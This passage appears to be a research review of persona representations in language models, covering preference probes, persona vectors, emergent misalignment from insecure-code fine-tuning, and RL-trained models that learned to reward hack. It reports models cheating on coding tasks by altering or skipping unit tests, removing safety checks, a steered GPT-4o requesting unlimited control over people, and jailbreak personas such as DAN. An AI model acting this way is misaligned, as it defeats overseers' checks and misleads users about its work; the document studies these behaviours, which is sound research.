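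Another test compared harmful replies with harmless ones on the same topics. Based on Gemma's activations, the harmful replies scored an average of 4.52 points lower under the Assistant persona but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe trained on a separate network that only encodes the text still scored the harmful replies lower. The preference vector therefore seems to represent something like what the current speaker considers good.

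Gilg and colleagues also showed that the vector affects choices. When they added it to the activations for one task's description and subtracted it from the other's, Gemma became more likely to choose the first task. Averaged over six personas, the chance of choosing a task rose from about 5% with the strongest push against it to about 95% with the strongest push towards it. In open-ended replies, the same vector appeared to make the evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian.

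These results suggest that the personas share a representation, but they count against treating it as a shared character. Personas with opposed values used the same direction, so finding it active in both coding and chat wouldn't show that the coding and chat characters want the same things. The researchers also found no clear sign of a preference common to all the personas, which one might expect if a single hidden agent were playing every part. This is some evidence against the shoggoth view that Marks and colleagues describe, though this kind of probe might miss a hidden agent's preferences.

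The sharing is also limited. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. Steering along the vector had no comparable effect in Qwen, the larger model. Most of the personas came from prompts, whereas agent training changes the weights. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the Assistant in either direction. Fine-tuned characters in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did show transfer, so the result may depend on the model or the kind of training. The conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* had called the representation "largely shared across personas", but the full paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

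### The same trait in different characters

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, puts more emphasis on differences between personas. Researchers often find a direction for a trait, known as a persona vector, by comparing activations when the default Assistant does and doesn't show the trait. This study also extracted directions while the model played other personas. A trait such as assertiveness had a different direction depending on the persona, and the differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. Where the directions differed more, steering and probes also worked differently.

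This doesn't contradict the preference results, because two directions can overlap without being the same. Suppose assertiveness corresponds to a direction u in the Assistant and v in a pirate, each of length 1. Moving the activations a distance c along u also moves them c(u · v) along v. If the cosine u · v were 0.6, for example, the Assistant's vector would still work on the pirate, but the push would be 60% of its intended size. Any cosine between 0 and 1 would make both sets of results possible.

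A coding agent presumably resembles the chat Assistant more than a pirate does, so a model probably represents the traits of the agent and the Assistant more similarly. No one has established how similarly by extracting a direction for a trait such as persistence from agent sessions and another from conversations, then comparing them. If the two directions were nearly the same, persistence learned in agent work could readily affect chat. Researchers would still need to measure whether the Assistant had become more persistent in chat, because a model can represent a trait the same way in both settings without showing it in both.

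### What other personas keep from the Assistant

A model's default speaker might leave traces even when the model plays someone else. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked for such traces in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

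The researchers compared three kinds of writing. In the first, the Assistant replied to users who expressed some emotion. In the second, the model replied to similar messages as a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot or a dog named Poppy. In the third, it wrote stories whose characters expressed emotions. They kept features that distinguished these conditions and had a consistent effect on the text, then counted how many each pair of conditions shared.

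| Layer (of 34) | Features common to Assistant and roleplay | Features common to Assistant and story |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30 | 1 |
| 17 | 44 | 7 |
| 22 | 24 | 4 |

Fifteen of the features brought out the Assistant in some way. Strengthening any of four features at layer 9 made the Assistant take over from the persona or narrator. With one of them, the model described what it would be like to play the part instead of playing it. Three of the four could bring the Assistant back even after the persona had replied in character. None of the 50 random directions tested at each layer had this effect.

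Other features represented the Assistant's traits. One, for validating and comforting the user, was active in at least 99.5% of replies from the Assistant and from each of the four personas. In the stories, the features for the Assistant's traits and identity were almost entirely inactive, except for one at the early layer. Danilov and colleagues conclude that the model builds roleplay personas, but not story characters, on the Assistant.

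This conclusion probably overstates the contrast. The researchers discarded features that were about equally active in all conditions, so the counts leave out much of what stories and Assistant replies might have in common. The Assistant and the personas also answered emotional users, while the story requests didn't involve anyone to comfort. Some traits attributed to the Assistant might be the network's response to an upset person, whichever character is replying. The replies were also only 50 tokens long. Still, the main findings held up in Llama-3.1-8B.

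The same study may help explain the drift in therapy-like conversations. One feature was active in all the stories and nearly all the replies from the janitor, robot and dog, but in only 4.3% of the Assistant's replies. Strengthening it made the writing more theatrical. It was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to one group of messages expressing stress, and some replies where it was active included stage directions. The researchers call the state it helps produce Immersive Simulation Mode.

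If the Assistant's features depend on replying to a user, a coding agent should have many of them, since it also works on a user's request. But the agent may take hundreds of steps between the user's messages, reading only machine output. Danilov and colleagues didn't test text from such stretches, so it isn't known whether these features stay active through a long run or return only when the agent writes to its user.

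### An agent that went back to being Claude

An accident with an always-on agent provides some evidence from outside ordinary chat. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes Paul, an assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user through Discord. Software regularly sent Paul a "heartbeat" message to make it check for work. One day the agent responded to a greeting by saying that it couldn't message the user on Discord, and it referred to Paul as someone else.

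Fraile Navarro first suspected that repeated heartbeats had gradually weakened the persona. He repeated the sequence with Paul's description in the system prompt throughout, and the fault never appeared in 46 tests. The software had caused the fault by including the description when a session began but leaving it out when the session resumed. The resumed session still had the conversation history, including everything Paul had said.

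This let him separate information about a character from the instruction to be that character.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Description present on every turn, 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
| Description missing after the first turn, 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 failed |
| Description missing, but a rich human conversation came first | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |
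| Description restored before the test message | 10 of 10 recovered |

A failure could be treating Paul as someone else, not recognising the Discord conversation, or replying with the code meant for a heartbeat. A single automated turn caused a failure in all ten sessions that had only one, so the effect didn't need to build up.

Some agents seemed to recover when the user contradicted them. Fraile Navarro then asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of the 18 recovered agents identified primarily as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. He had revised the scoring scheme after seeing the answers. Under the original scheme, the counts were 0 of 18 and 15 of 17. In another test, the user's message didn't mention Paul's name. None of the ten agents showed obvious confusion, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked.

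This model therefore appears to return to the Claude identity when nothing maintains a different one, both as an agent and in chat. Training may not be the only reason. Even without Paul's description, the session still had about 27,000 characters of system prompt from Claude Code, the software on which the experiments ran, and the agent could have taken its identity partly from that prompt. Repeating the test with no system prompt would help separate the prompt's effect from that of training.

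The experiment also partly supports the view that characters are tied to cues, because the kind of turn the model had just read affected which character answered next. After the description disappeared, the model remained Paul in conversation with a human but returned to Claude after one automated message. But Fraile Navarro tested only one model with one assigned persona and mainly asked who was speaking. He didn't measure whether Paul and Claude differed in honesty or persistence, so the rest of the character may have stayed the same when the name changed.

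### Recognising its own writing

A self-model should include some idea of which words are one's own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles under 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate and Shakespeare. It then read the summaries as each persona and as the default Assistant, and judged whether it had written them.

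Personas usually recognised their own work, claiming it with an average probability of 0.78. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89, about the same as for its own (0.85 to 0.88), but the pirate's with a probability of 0.05. It also claimed text from the base model. It seems to have recognised text it could have written, rather than remembering what it had written.

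To explain the judgements, G. measured entropy, the network's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads. The entropy at each position is H = −Σ p log p, summed over the probability p of every possible next token. The Assistant tended to reject a persona's writing when its entropy on the text was much higher than that persona's (a correlation of −0.81). It also rejected more of the writing by personas whose activations were far from its own (−0.88).

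A similar comparison between reader and writer failed when the reader was a distinctive character such as the pirate or a dragon. The best predictor for such readers was how much less uncertain they were than the Assistant would have been about the same text:

ΔH = H(Assistant) − H(reader).

A pirate persona judging a dragon persona's summary seemed to compare itself with the Assistant, even though the Assistant had no part in the exchange. G. also tried every other persona as the reference for comparison. For seven of the eight most distinctive readers, the Assistant was among the three best of the 23 references. It was a poor reference for readers similar to itself, possibly because there was little difference to measure.

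G. suggests that the network checks whether the current character or the Assistant wrote the text. He calls this speculative because he didn't find the circuit that would do this. The findings about particular pairs of characters are correlational, and a rule based on them predicted the judgements of personas left out of the fit only moderately well (correlation 0.47).

If the explanation is right, the model can still use the Assistant as a reference while it plays another character. This supports a shared default character more than a shared self-model, because each persona mostly claimed its own writing, so what the model counted as its own changed with the persona. Researchers could apply the same method to agent work by asking a chat Assistant to pick out its own terminal commands and progress reports from those of another model. Success would suggest that the model has one self-model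 across chat and agent work, although it might only be recognising a familiar style.

### Who writes the reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. On one view, these are the Assistant's private thoughts, which the network writes by predicting how a knowledgeable, helpful character would think. Reinforcing a habit in the reasoning, such as trying again after a dead end, would then change the Assistant. On the other view, the tokens are working space for a computation that produces the Assistant's answer, much as a playwright's notes help produce a character's lines. Training could then make a habit common in the reasoning without making it part of the Assistant's character.

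The second view is plausible because training that scores only the final answer can reward reasoning in a form the Assistant would never use with a person. But the network that produces this reasoning learned to write it from human writing, and the reasoning appears after the Assistant's label in the transcript. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant explains what a post-trained model does, so their account doesn't settle the question.

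The answer may also differ from passage to passage. A line such as "try 7, too small, try 8" shows no character, while "the user won't check this, so I can skip it" expresses a motive and raises the question of whose motive it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely denied a sum it had just worked out, which shows that a model's answer can also contradict its reasoning.

Reasoning might even contain several characters. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) used a language model to identify the different perspectives in chains of thought and fill in a ten-question personality test for each one. The results can describe how varied the text is, but they can't show that the network represents several speakers, since one person thinking carefully may also argue both sides. The language model may also find more perspectives than are there because it was asked to look for them.

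Studies of activations have not yet shown whether coding, reasoning and conversation share an internal character. Lu and colleagues list reasoning models as a subject for future work on the Assistant Axis. Ding and colleagues included models with different levels of reasoning and found that the level alone didn't explain which models drifted, but they scored the final answers, not the reasoning.

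Researchers could test the two views by recording a reasoning model's position on the axis throughout its chain of thought and again during its answer. Because the axis comes from finished replies, a lower position in the chain of thought might only reflect rough, abbreviated writing. They could check this by asking the Assistant to include equally rough notes in its answer. If those notes were close to the Assistant end and the private reasoning was not, the difference would be hard to attribute to style, and it would be more likely that reasoning is a separate computation.

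## Whether changing the internal character changes behaviour elsewhere

Even if a network represents the same Assistant character in a terminal and in a chat, training in one setting might leave that representation unchanged and affect behaviour in some other way. To find out, researchers have to observe training change the representation, then change it themselves and see whether behaviour changes too. The best experiments of this kind study emergent misalignment, which a few thousand training examples can cause and a grader can easily recognise.

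### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied what changed inside GPT-4o after it learned to write insecure code or give bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool Danilov and colleagues used to find the Assistant's features in Gemma. Wang's team trained theirs on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model as the model processed ordinary pre-training text. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features and used only 64 of them to describe each token.

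The search had four steps:

1. The researchers recorded how active each feature was, on average, over 44 test questions, both before and after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the model with each feature, adding a multiple of its direction d to the activations of every token (h ← h + αd). They looked for features that made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and made the misaligned versions behave better when subtracted. They limited α so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
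4. They read the texts that activated the ten strongest features most.

Feature 10 had the greatest control over misalignment. In web text, it was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime pilots joking about shooting at mansions. In chat logs, it was active on jailbreaks, especially those in which the user told the model to play a character without rules. Its activity separated these persona jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the feature seemed to represent a type of character more than a harmful topic, the researchers called it the toxic persona. When they steered the original GPT-4o with this feature and offered the model a wish, its reply was a request for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

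Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm, including one for sarcastically bad advice. The toxic persona made GPT-4o recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire did reduce its accuracy. None of the fine-tuned models behaved quite like a model steered with a single feature, so training probably brings out a mixture of characters rather than just one.

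The same work suggests why training would bring them out. Steering the original GPT-4o towards the toxic persona lowered its loss on every dataset of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every dataset of correct advice. The steered model was therefore better at predicting bad advice before it had been trained on any of these datasets. This is consistent with the persona selection model.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning again made features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception more active, and features for safety and the Assistant's identity less active. Steering with single features made aligned models misaligned up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to their original rates of misalignment.

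They also traced the features to web documents, many of them about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on synthetic requests and responses with the same content did. The format may matter because it makes the Assistant the speaker. But it can't be the only factor, since Wang and colleagues found that real vulnerable code and people's wrong answers to maths questions barely activated the toxic persona, even when the code was presented as replies to requests. Ordinary human error seems to be weaker evidence of a bad character than errors a language model was asked to produce.

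### Personas in a reasoning model's own words

For reinforcement learning, the evidence comes from o3-mini's written reasoning before and after Wang and colleagues rewarded it for inaccurate answers. Before this training, o3-mini often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT. Afterwards, it sometimes mentioned a different persona, such as "AntiGPT", a "bad boy" persona, or DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), a jailbreak character. A judge model found such references on many more prompts after this training than after training that rewarded accurate answers.

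The graders only gave scores and never described a character to imitate, so the "bad boy" persona must have come from the model itself. This is good evidence that RL can bring out a persona. It is weaker evidence that the persona caused the bad answers, because the model mentioned it only occasionally and might have done so to make sense of answers it was going to give anyway. The team also had to choose checkpoints carefully, since o3-mini became less coherent as well as more misaligned during training.

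The misalignment was easy to reverse in GPT-4o, at least in its answers. The researchers took a version trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it for 35 steps, with four good examples in each. Secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. But after the health advice, the toxic persona was still more active than it had been originally, and the model wrote insecure code more often than the version retrained on secure code. Developers who correct a model's conversation may therefore leave in place part of the internal change and the trained behaviour that caused it.

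### Measuring a shift in character

Researchers who already have a trait in mind can use a simpler method. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. If h stands for the model's activations, the vector for a trait is

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait).

To see what training has done, the researcher gives the model the same prompts before and after, and averages how far its activations have moved along v:

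shift = mean[(h_after − h_before) · v / |v|].

A positive shift means the model's activations have become more like its activations when it shows the trait. Training can also move the activations in many other directions, so researchers often divide the shift by the size of the total change, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared this measure with behaviour in Qwen2.5-32B. They fine-tuned the model on insecure code in several ways, including with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions the change can have. They computed a persona direction from LoRA-trained models that had become misaligned, using the difference between average activations on misaligned and aligned answers.

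| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The shift and the misalignment fall together, though the direction came from LoRA-trained models, which may inflate the match in the LoRA rows. Drake and Eberstadt think the few weights LoRA adds don't have room for a separate way of writing insecure code, so the training uses a persona the model already has. In their view, full fine-tuning can change all the weights, so the model can learn the code alone. This qualifies Soligo and colleagues' finding that narrow solutions take special effort, because here full fine-tuning produced one without a penalty to encourage it.

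The internal character can also shift without visible misbehaviour. When Wang and colleagues trained models on a mix of good and bad examples, the toxic persona feature became more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. This makes the feature a useful early warning. But if agent training produced a small shift in chat, users might not notice any difference.

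A test that compares a model before and after RL requires a vector that keeps its meaning throughout training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that vectors can do this. It extracted vectors for four traits from pre-training checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and RL with checkable answers.

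### Weakened safety training or a new character

Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement back towards the base model, which Giordani's explanation of emergent misalignment predicts. They used the difference between the chat model's and base model's activations as a second direction, which was almost perpendicular to the persona direction.

Every fine-tuned version of the chat model moved far back towards the base model, with cosines between about −0.75 and −0.80, whether it was trained on secure or insecure code. Only LoRA training on insecure code also moved the model towards the misaligned persona, and only the models trained this way became broadly misaligned. In this chat model, then, partly undoing earlier training wasn't enough to cause the misbehaviour.

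Loss of the Assistant's usual character may still contribute. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. The feature with the largest fall is most active on the marker that opens each of the Assistant's replies, and in web text it responds to clear, practical explanations. When OpenAI restored its activity by steering, every misaligned model's score on the misalignment test fell below 1%, and less than 1% of answers were incoherent.

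### Changing the character during training

Researchers can also intervene during fine-tuning. As Drake and Eberstadt describe it, Chen and colleagues limit a trait by adding its vector to the model's activations while it trains. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the training examples change the weights less to produce it. When the researchers stop adding the vector, the model shows less of the trait than it would have if trained without it. Inoculation prompting works similarly, but uses an instruction instead of a vector.

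Drake and Eberstadt tried the reverse on Qwen2.5-7B, subtracting the persona direction while the model learned from bad medical advice. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%. The researchers suggest that the optimiser compensated by building more of the persona into the weights. The result is good evidence that this direction matters to what the model learns, but it also means that pushing a model away from a bad character during training can make it more misaligned.

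Removing a direction entirely has a different effect from subtracting a fixed amount. If v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, the operation is

h ← h − (h · v̂)v̂.

During training, the weights can offset a fixed subtraction by producing a larger component along v̂, but this operation removes that component whatever its size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) applied it to a small set of directions throughout the fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B on bad advice. To find the directions, Nadaf had the original model read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Since the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker.

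When Nadaf removed those directions during training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. The first set of directions overlapped considerably with the Assistant Axis, so Nadaf repeated the experiment after taking out the overlap, and the rate was still zero.

But the model also seems not to have learned the bad advice. Its score for following the training examples dropped from 0.902 to 0.000, so the intervention may have prevented the broad misalignment by stopping the model from learning the advice. However, the score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, so anything that made all the answers better aligned would have lowered it too. For the same reason, Nadaf doesn't treat the perfect score of a harmless fine-tune under the same intervention as independent evidence that the model could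 still learn other things. Giving reckless advice in even one field may require the character that Nadaf removed. In agent training, blocking a character might likewise block a skill that depends on it.

### How much of the behaviour passes through the character

These tools could test whether agent training affects chat through the Assistant's character:

1. Extract a vector for the trait from ordinary conversations, before any agent training.
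2. Train one copy of the model only on agent tasks that reward the trait, and a second copy on the same tasks with scoring that doesn't.
3. Give both copies chat prompts with no code or tools in them, and measure the shift along the vector.
4. Subtract the extra shift from the first copy's activations while it chats, and count how often the behaviour still appears.

The mediated share, the part of the effect that passes through the character, would then be

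(trained rate − rate after removal) / (trained rate − baseline rate).

Suppose that in 20% of chats the first copy pressures a user who has said no, and the second copy never does. If subtracting the shift reduces the rate to 5%, the estimate is (20 − 5)/(20 − 0), or 75%. If the second copy already did it in 4% of chats, the estimate would be (20 − 5)/(20 − 4), or about 94%, because the trait's reward would account for only 16 of the 20 percentage points. The subtraction should return the model to its former position along the vector, because removing the direction entirely would also remove whatever the original Assistant used it for.

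Drake and Eberstadt's results allow a rough version of this calculation, although they removed the whole direction and trained on medical advice. Their Qwen2.5-32B model gave misaligned answers 21.4% of the time after training on bad medical advice, and 9.8% after they removed its persona direction at the most sensitive layers. Removing random directions left the rate near 22%. A model trained on good medical advice gave misaligned answers 1.0% of the time, so the estimated share of the increase eliminated by removing the persona direction is (21.4 − 9.8)/(21.4 − 1.0), or 57%.

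When the researchers instead removed the direction at every layer, the rate fell to 3.1%, which would make the mediated share 90%. But this also made the answers less coherent, and the researchers counted incoherent answers as not misaligned, so part of the additional fall may come from the loss of coherence.

Nadaf's estimate is lower. Removing his directions from a model after training reduced its misalignment by 36%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. The character may have mattered more for learning the behaviour than for carrying it out, or the intervention may have missed some of the directions involved.

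A persona direction taken from one kind of training could easily miss characters involved in another. Drake and Eberstadt found that removing the direction from insecure-code training did not help the model trained on harmful medical advice. They also compared directions from four kinds of harmful data, after correcting for directions that vary a lot in any text. The code and medical directions had a cosine of 0.27, and the financial-advice and extreme-sports directions had a cosine of 0.04. The extent of the overlap remains in dispute, because Soligo and colleagues had reported a common direction, and Nadaf also found that models trained on different harmful advice had shifted in nearly the same way. If each kind of training uses a partly different character, an estimate of the character's role in agent training could be near zero when it relies on a vector from insecure code, even if a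 character carries most of the effect.

### When suppression doesn't reveal a cause

The mediation formula assumes that removing the shift works by undoing what training did. But steering can also block a behaviour that has some other cause, just as a sedative can calm someone whatever made them angry. One of the ten features that best re-aligned OpenAI's misaligned models represents sad news, such as grief-filled notices. Its activity had fallen during training, but that fall probably didn't make GPT-4o malicious. More likely, steering a model towards solemn writing makes it less able to write like an exaggerated villain.

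OpenAI checked this by steering the original model in the opposite direction. Subtracting many of the features that had re-aligned the misaligned models did little to misalign it. Adding the toxic persona feature, however, did misalign the original model, and subtracting that feature re-aligned the misaligned ones. OpenAI therefore describes the misaligned personas as driving misaligned behaviour and the helpful Assistant features as protecting against it.

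A further control would apply the same subtraction to bad behaviour with a known, different cause. Suppose researchers train another copy to insert a memorised pushy sentence in 20% of chats. If the subtraction lowers this to 12%, it blocks 40% of pushy behaviour whatever its cause. Blocking alone would then also have lowered the agent-trained copy's rate from 20% to 12%, and only the further drop to 5% would be evidence of the character's effect. The estimate would be 7/20, or 35%, instead of 75%. This assumes that blocking has the same proportional effect on both copies and that the memorised sentence does not depend on the character.

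Adding the shift to the original model would be the reverse test of the same claim. If the shift alone raised the rate from zero to 6%, it would account for 30% of the effect, even though removing it had eliminated 75%. Both figures could be right if the behaviour needed a changed character and something else from agent training, such as skill at planning.

When researchers add a direction to a model, the amount they add should match what training produced. Nadaf raised misalignment to 45.4% by adding his directions to a model that had never had the bad training, but he increased the amount until he got a strong effect. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pre-training. About 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions. Both experiments show that the directions can cause misbehaviour, but neither shows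 how much misbehaviour fine-tuning caused through them.

Some other controls would help too:

- **A random direction that removes as much activity.** Nadaf's random directions matched the persona directions in number, but they may have carried less of the network's activity. Removing them might have done less damage for that reason alone.
- **Tests of unrelated abilities.** The model should still complete its agent tasks and play a villain on request. If it can't, the intervention has removed more than a change in the Assistant.
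- **A check on how distinct the personas are.** Costa and Vicente suggest that harmful fine-tuning may damage the model's ability to keep personas apart. They propose adding a training objective that preserves how each persona answers questionnaires, then checking whether the Assistant still becomes more harmful.
- **An attempt to bring the behaviour back.** Nadaf edited the persona directions out of a trained model's weights, but the same dose as before restored the misalignment. About 97% of the direction he then extracted lay in the space he had cleared.

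### Whether emergent misalignment is robust

All of this depends on emergent misalignment being a real change in the model. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how robust that change is. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase made the model misaligned, as earlier studies would predict. About 40 safe examples then seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect, as though the model had become resistant to it.

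The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and risky advice could make the model misaligned again. They also looked for a sudden turn in the LoRA weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They saw one in the first phase, but it didn't coincide with the change in behaviour or recur in the later phases.

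The misalignment appeared in every version of the experiment, so "mirage" describes the quick re-alignment better than it describes the misalignment. The result casts some doubt on how easily good examples re-align other models, and researchers could check the results for those models by matching the lengths of good and bad answers. It is only weak evidence against the toxic persona, because Rao and colleagues measured how the weights changed direction during training and didn't steer the model with persona features.

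Other results raise doubts about the comparison with "educational" code, which is central to the claim that the model learns about the speaker. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on both datasets, the models trained on insecure code were misaligned 1.8% to 5.2% of the time and those trained on educational code 4.5% to 8.0%, the opposite of the original pattern. He did find the expected difference at the first step of training, where the insecure framing of identical code pushed the model further towards misaligned answers on 69% of test prompts. But the difference was small, and ordinary chat data pushed the model slightly further still.

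The size of the effect also depends heavily on how researchers train the model. Drake and Eberstadt found almost no broad misalignment when they updated all of Qwen2.5-32B's weights on insecure code, but about 22% when they used bad medical advice instead. How openly harmful the data is doesn't explain the difference, since advice on extreme sports was the most openly dangerous and produced only 6.4%. They suspect the effect depends on how close the training task already is to the misaligned persona, and whether the model has the capacity to learn the task separately.

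Emergent misalignment therefore occurs in many models, including GPT-4o and several open-weight families, but a given dataset doesn't produce a fixed amount of it. The carryover of traits from agent training probably varies too. If two developers train models on similar tasks by different methods, only one of the models might carry a trait into chat.

### The missing test on agent training

No published study seems to have run the whole mediation test on a model trained with agentic RL. Wang and colleagues came closest. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tasks, where the cheating consisted of changing or skipping the unit tests or hardcoding the expected results. They compared it with a model trained on examples without cheating.

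The cheating model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active in it than in the comparison model on those questions. The cheating model was also more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools the answer required, to remove safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and to invent facts about events after its training data ended. So training on code changed both a persona feature and behaviour on other kinds of prompt.

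The toxic persona probably doesn't explain all of that behaviour. Steering the original GPT-4o with it made the model remove more safety checks and invent more facts, but didn't increase false claims that depended on missing tools. A different feature, active in conversations where one character deceives another, did increase those claims. The researchers don't report removing either feature from the cheating model, which would show how much each contributes. That model was also trained to imitate single answers. The researchers did study an o3-mini model that learned to cheat through RL, but the autoencoder came from GPT-4o.

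Running the test on a production agent would be harder. Wang and colleagues warn that after longer training, a dictionary of features learned from the base model may no longer describe the network well, and researchers may need to learn a new one from the base and trained models together. Developers also train the same model on conversation, so the test would need a copy trained without the agent tasks or one trained without the chat data.

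The result also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applied persona vectors to models playing strategic games and found that what a model said could differ from the strategy it played. A researcher who measured only whether the Assistant sounded insistent could miss a model that politely keeps returning to the plan the user turned down.

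## What reinforcement learning on coding tasks does to conversation

RL readily teaches a model to exploit flaws in how a coding task is scored, but researchers disagree about what else the model learns. In supervised fine-tuning, imitating a few thousand bad answers can change how a model talks, and Wang and colleagues saw misalignment spread in o3-mini when they rewarded bad answers directly. When an agent cheats to pass tests, the training signal is less explicit, because the score records only that the tests passed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models became broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack, and that chat-style safety training then improved their behaviour more in chat than on agent tasks. Attempts to get a similar result with openly available models have had mixed success.

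### Models that cheat at code and chat as before

The clearest negative result comes from Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026). They trained two open-weight models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b, on a large and varied set of coding tasks with exploitable scoring. They adapted some tasks from existing benchmarks and built others so that no single trick would work everywhere. Without being told that the exploits existed, both models found them by trial and error, and GPT-OSS sometimes found a general trick that the researchers thought they had ruled out.

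In its reasoning, GPT-OSS usually considered an honest solution, wrote something like "let's cheat", and then thought at length about how to do it. Kimi also cheated, sometimes in several careful steps, but the researchers never saw it write that it was cheating.

They then tested how far the change had spread.

| Test | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar tasks with exploitable scoring, mostly coding | Much more cheating on some, little on others |
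| The eight standard questions used after insecure-code training | About 1% misaligned or less, with no clear change |
| Questions about the model's goals, and about whether reward hacking is bad | No clear change |
| Petri, in which another language model probes the target over many turns | No significant change (GPT-OSS only) |
| Six tests from the Anthropic study, covering sabotage, deception and similar behaviour | Near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one both before and after training |

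In conversation, therefore, a model that wrote "let's cheat" during a coding task gave much the same opinion of cheating as before. The researchers also talked with the models at various stages of training and noticed nothing that seemed misaligned.

Both models became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov repeated the original emergent misalignment experiment with supervised fine-tuning. The tests could therefore detect a change of character in these models, and the cheating they had learned through RL didn't produce one.

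The researchers also tried to provoke the effect by adding a prompt, partway through training, that said cheating was unsafe, unacceptable and a sign of a misaligned model. Under the persona selection model, cheating despite such a prompt should be much stronger evidence of bad character than cheating without one. The cheating dropped briefly and then returned, but the misalignment scores didn't change. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the warning. By then they had well-practised ways to cheat, so they may have learned to ignore the prompt without learning anything about disobedience. Including the warning from the first step of training would be a better test.

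A reader asked whether the team had tried prompts that resembled the training tasks, since conditional misalignment might appear only on those prompts. The published results don't include the standard questions in a coding format, so the models could still have a bad character that appears only in response to coding cues. That would matter less to someone chatting about a divorce than a change in the default Assistant would.

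### A toolkit of tricks

Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of cheating strategies and a slight preference for using them over honest attempts. On this explanation, a strategy transfers when a new task resembles one where it worked before, and conversation stays the same because it gives the model nothing to use the strategies on.

Their evidence is that cheating spread unevenly to new tasks. The trained models cheated heavily in some tasks but missed exploits in others that the researchers thought were obvious. A model with a general drive for reward should cheat somewhat more wherever it can gain by cheating. The models often stopped after trying their first approach, even if it failed. In one maze task, a model could have found the scoring program by looking through the files. It rarely looked, but when it did, it exploited the scoring.

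The models therefore transferred the tricks they had learned to new tasks more readily than the drive to keep searching for tricks. A small penalty for long answers during training may have discouraged them from exploring. The models may also not have been capable enough to learn a general drive for reward, since it would have scored well in training if they had learned it.

The cheating that the models learned can't be entirely specific to code, because it also increased on the non-coding part of *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of requests with scoring that a model can game. But those requests still state or hint at the scoring method. The models changed very little on tests where they had no reward to guess at, and most conversations have no such reward either. The models might be more likely to cheat when a user asks for a grade, a word count or a checklist than when a user wants to talk.

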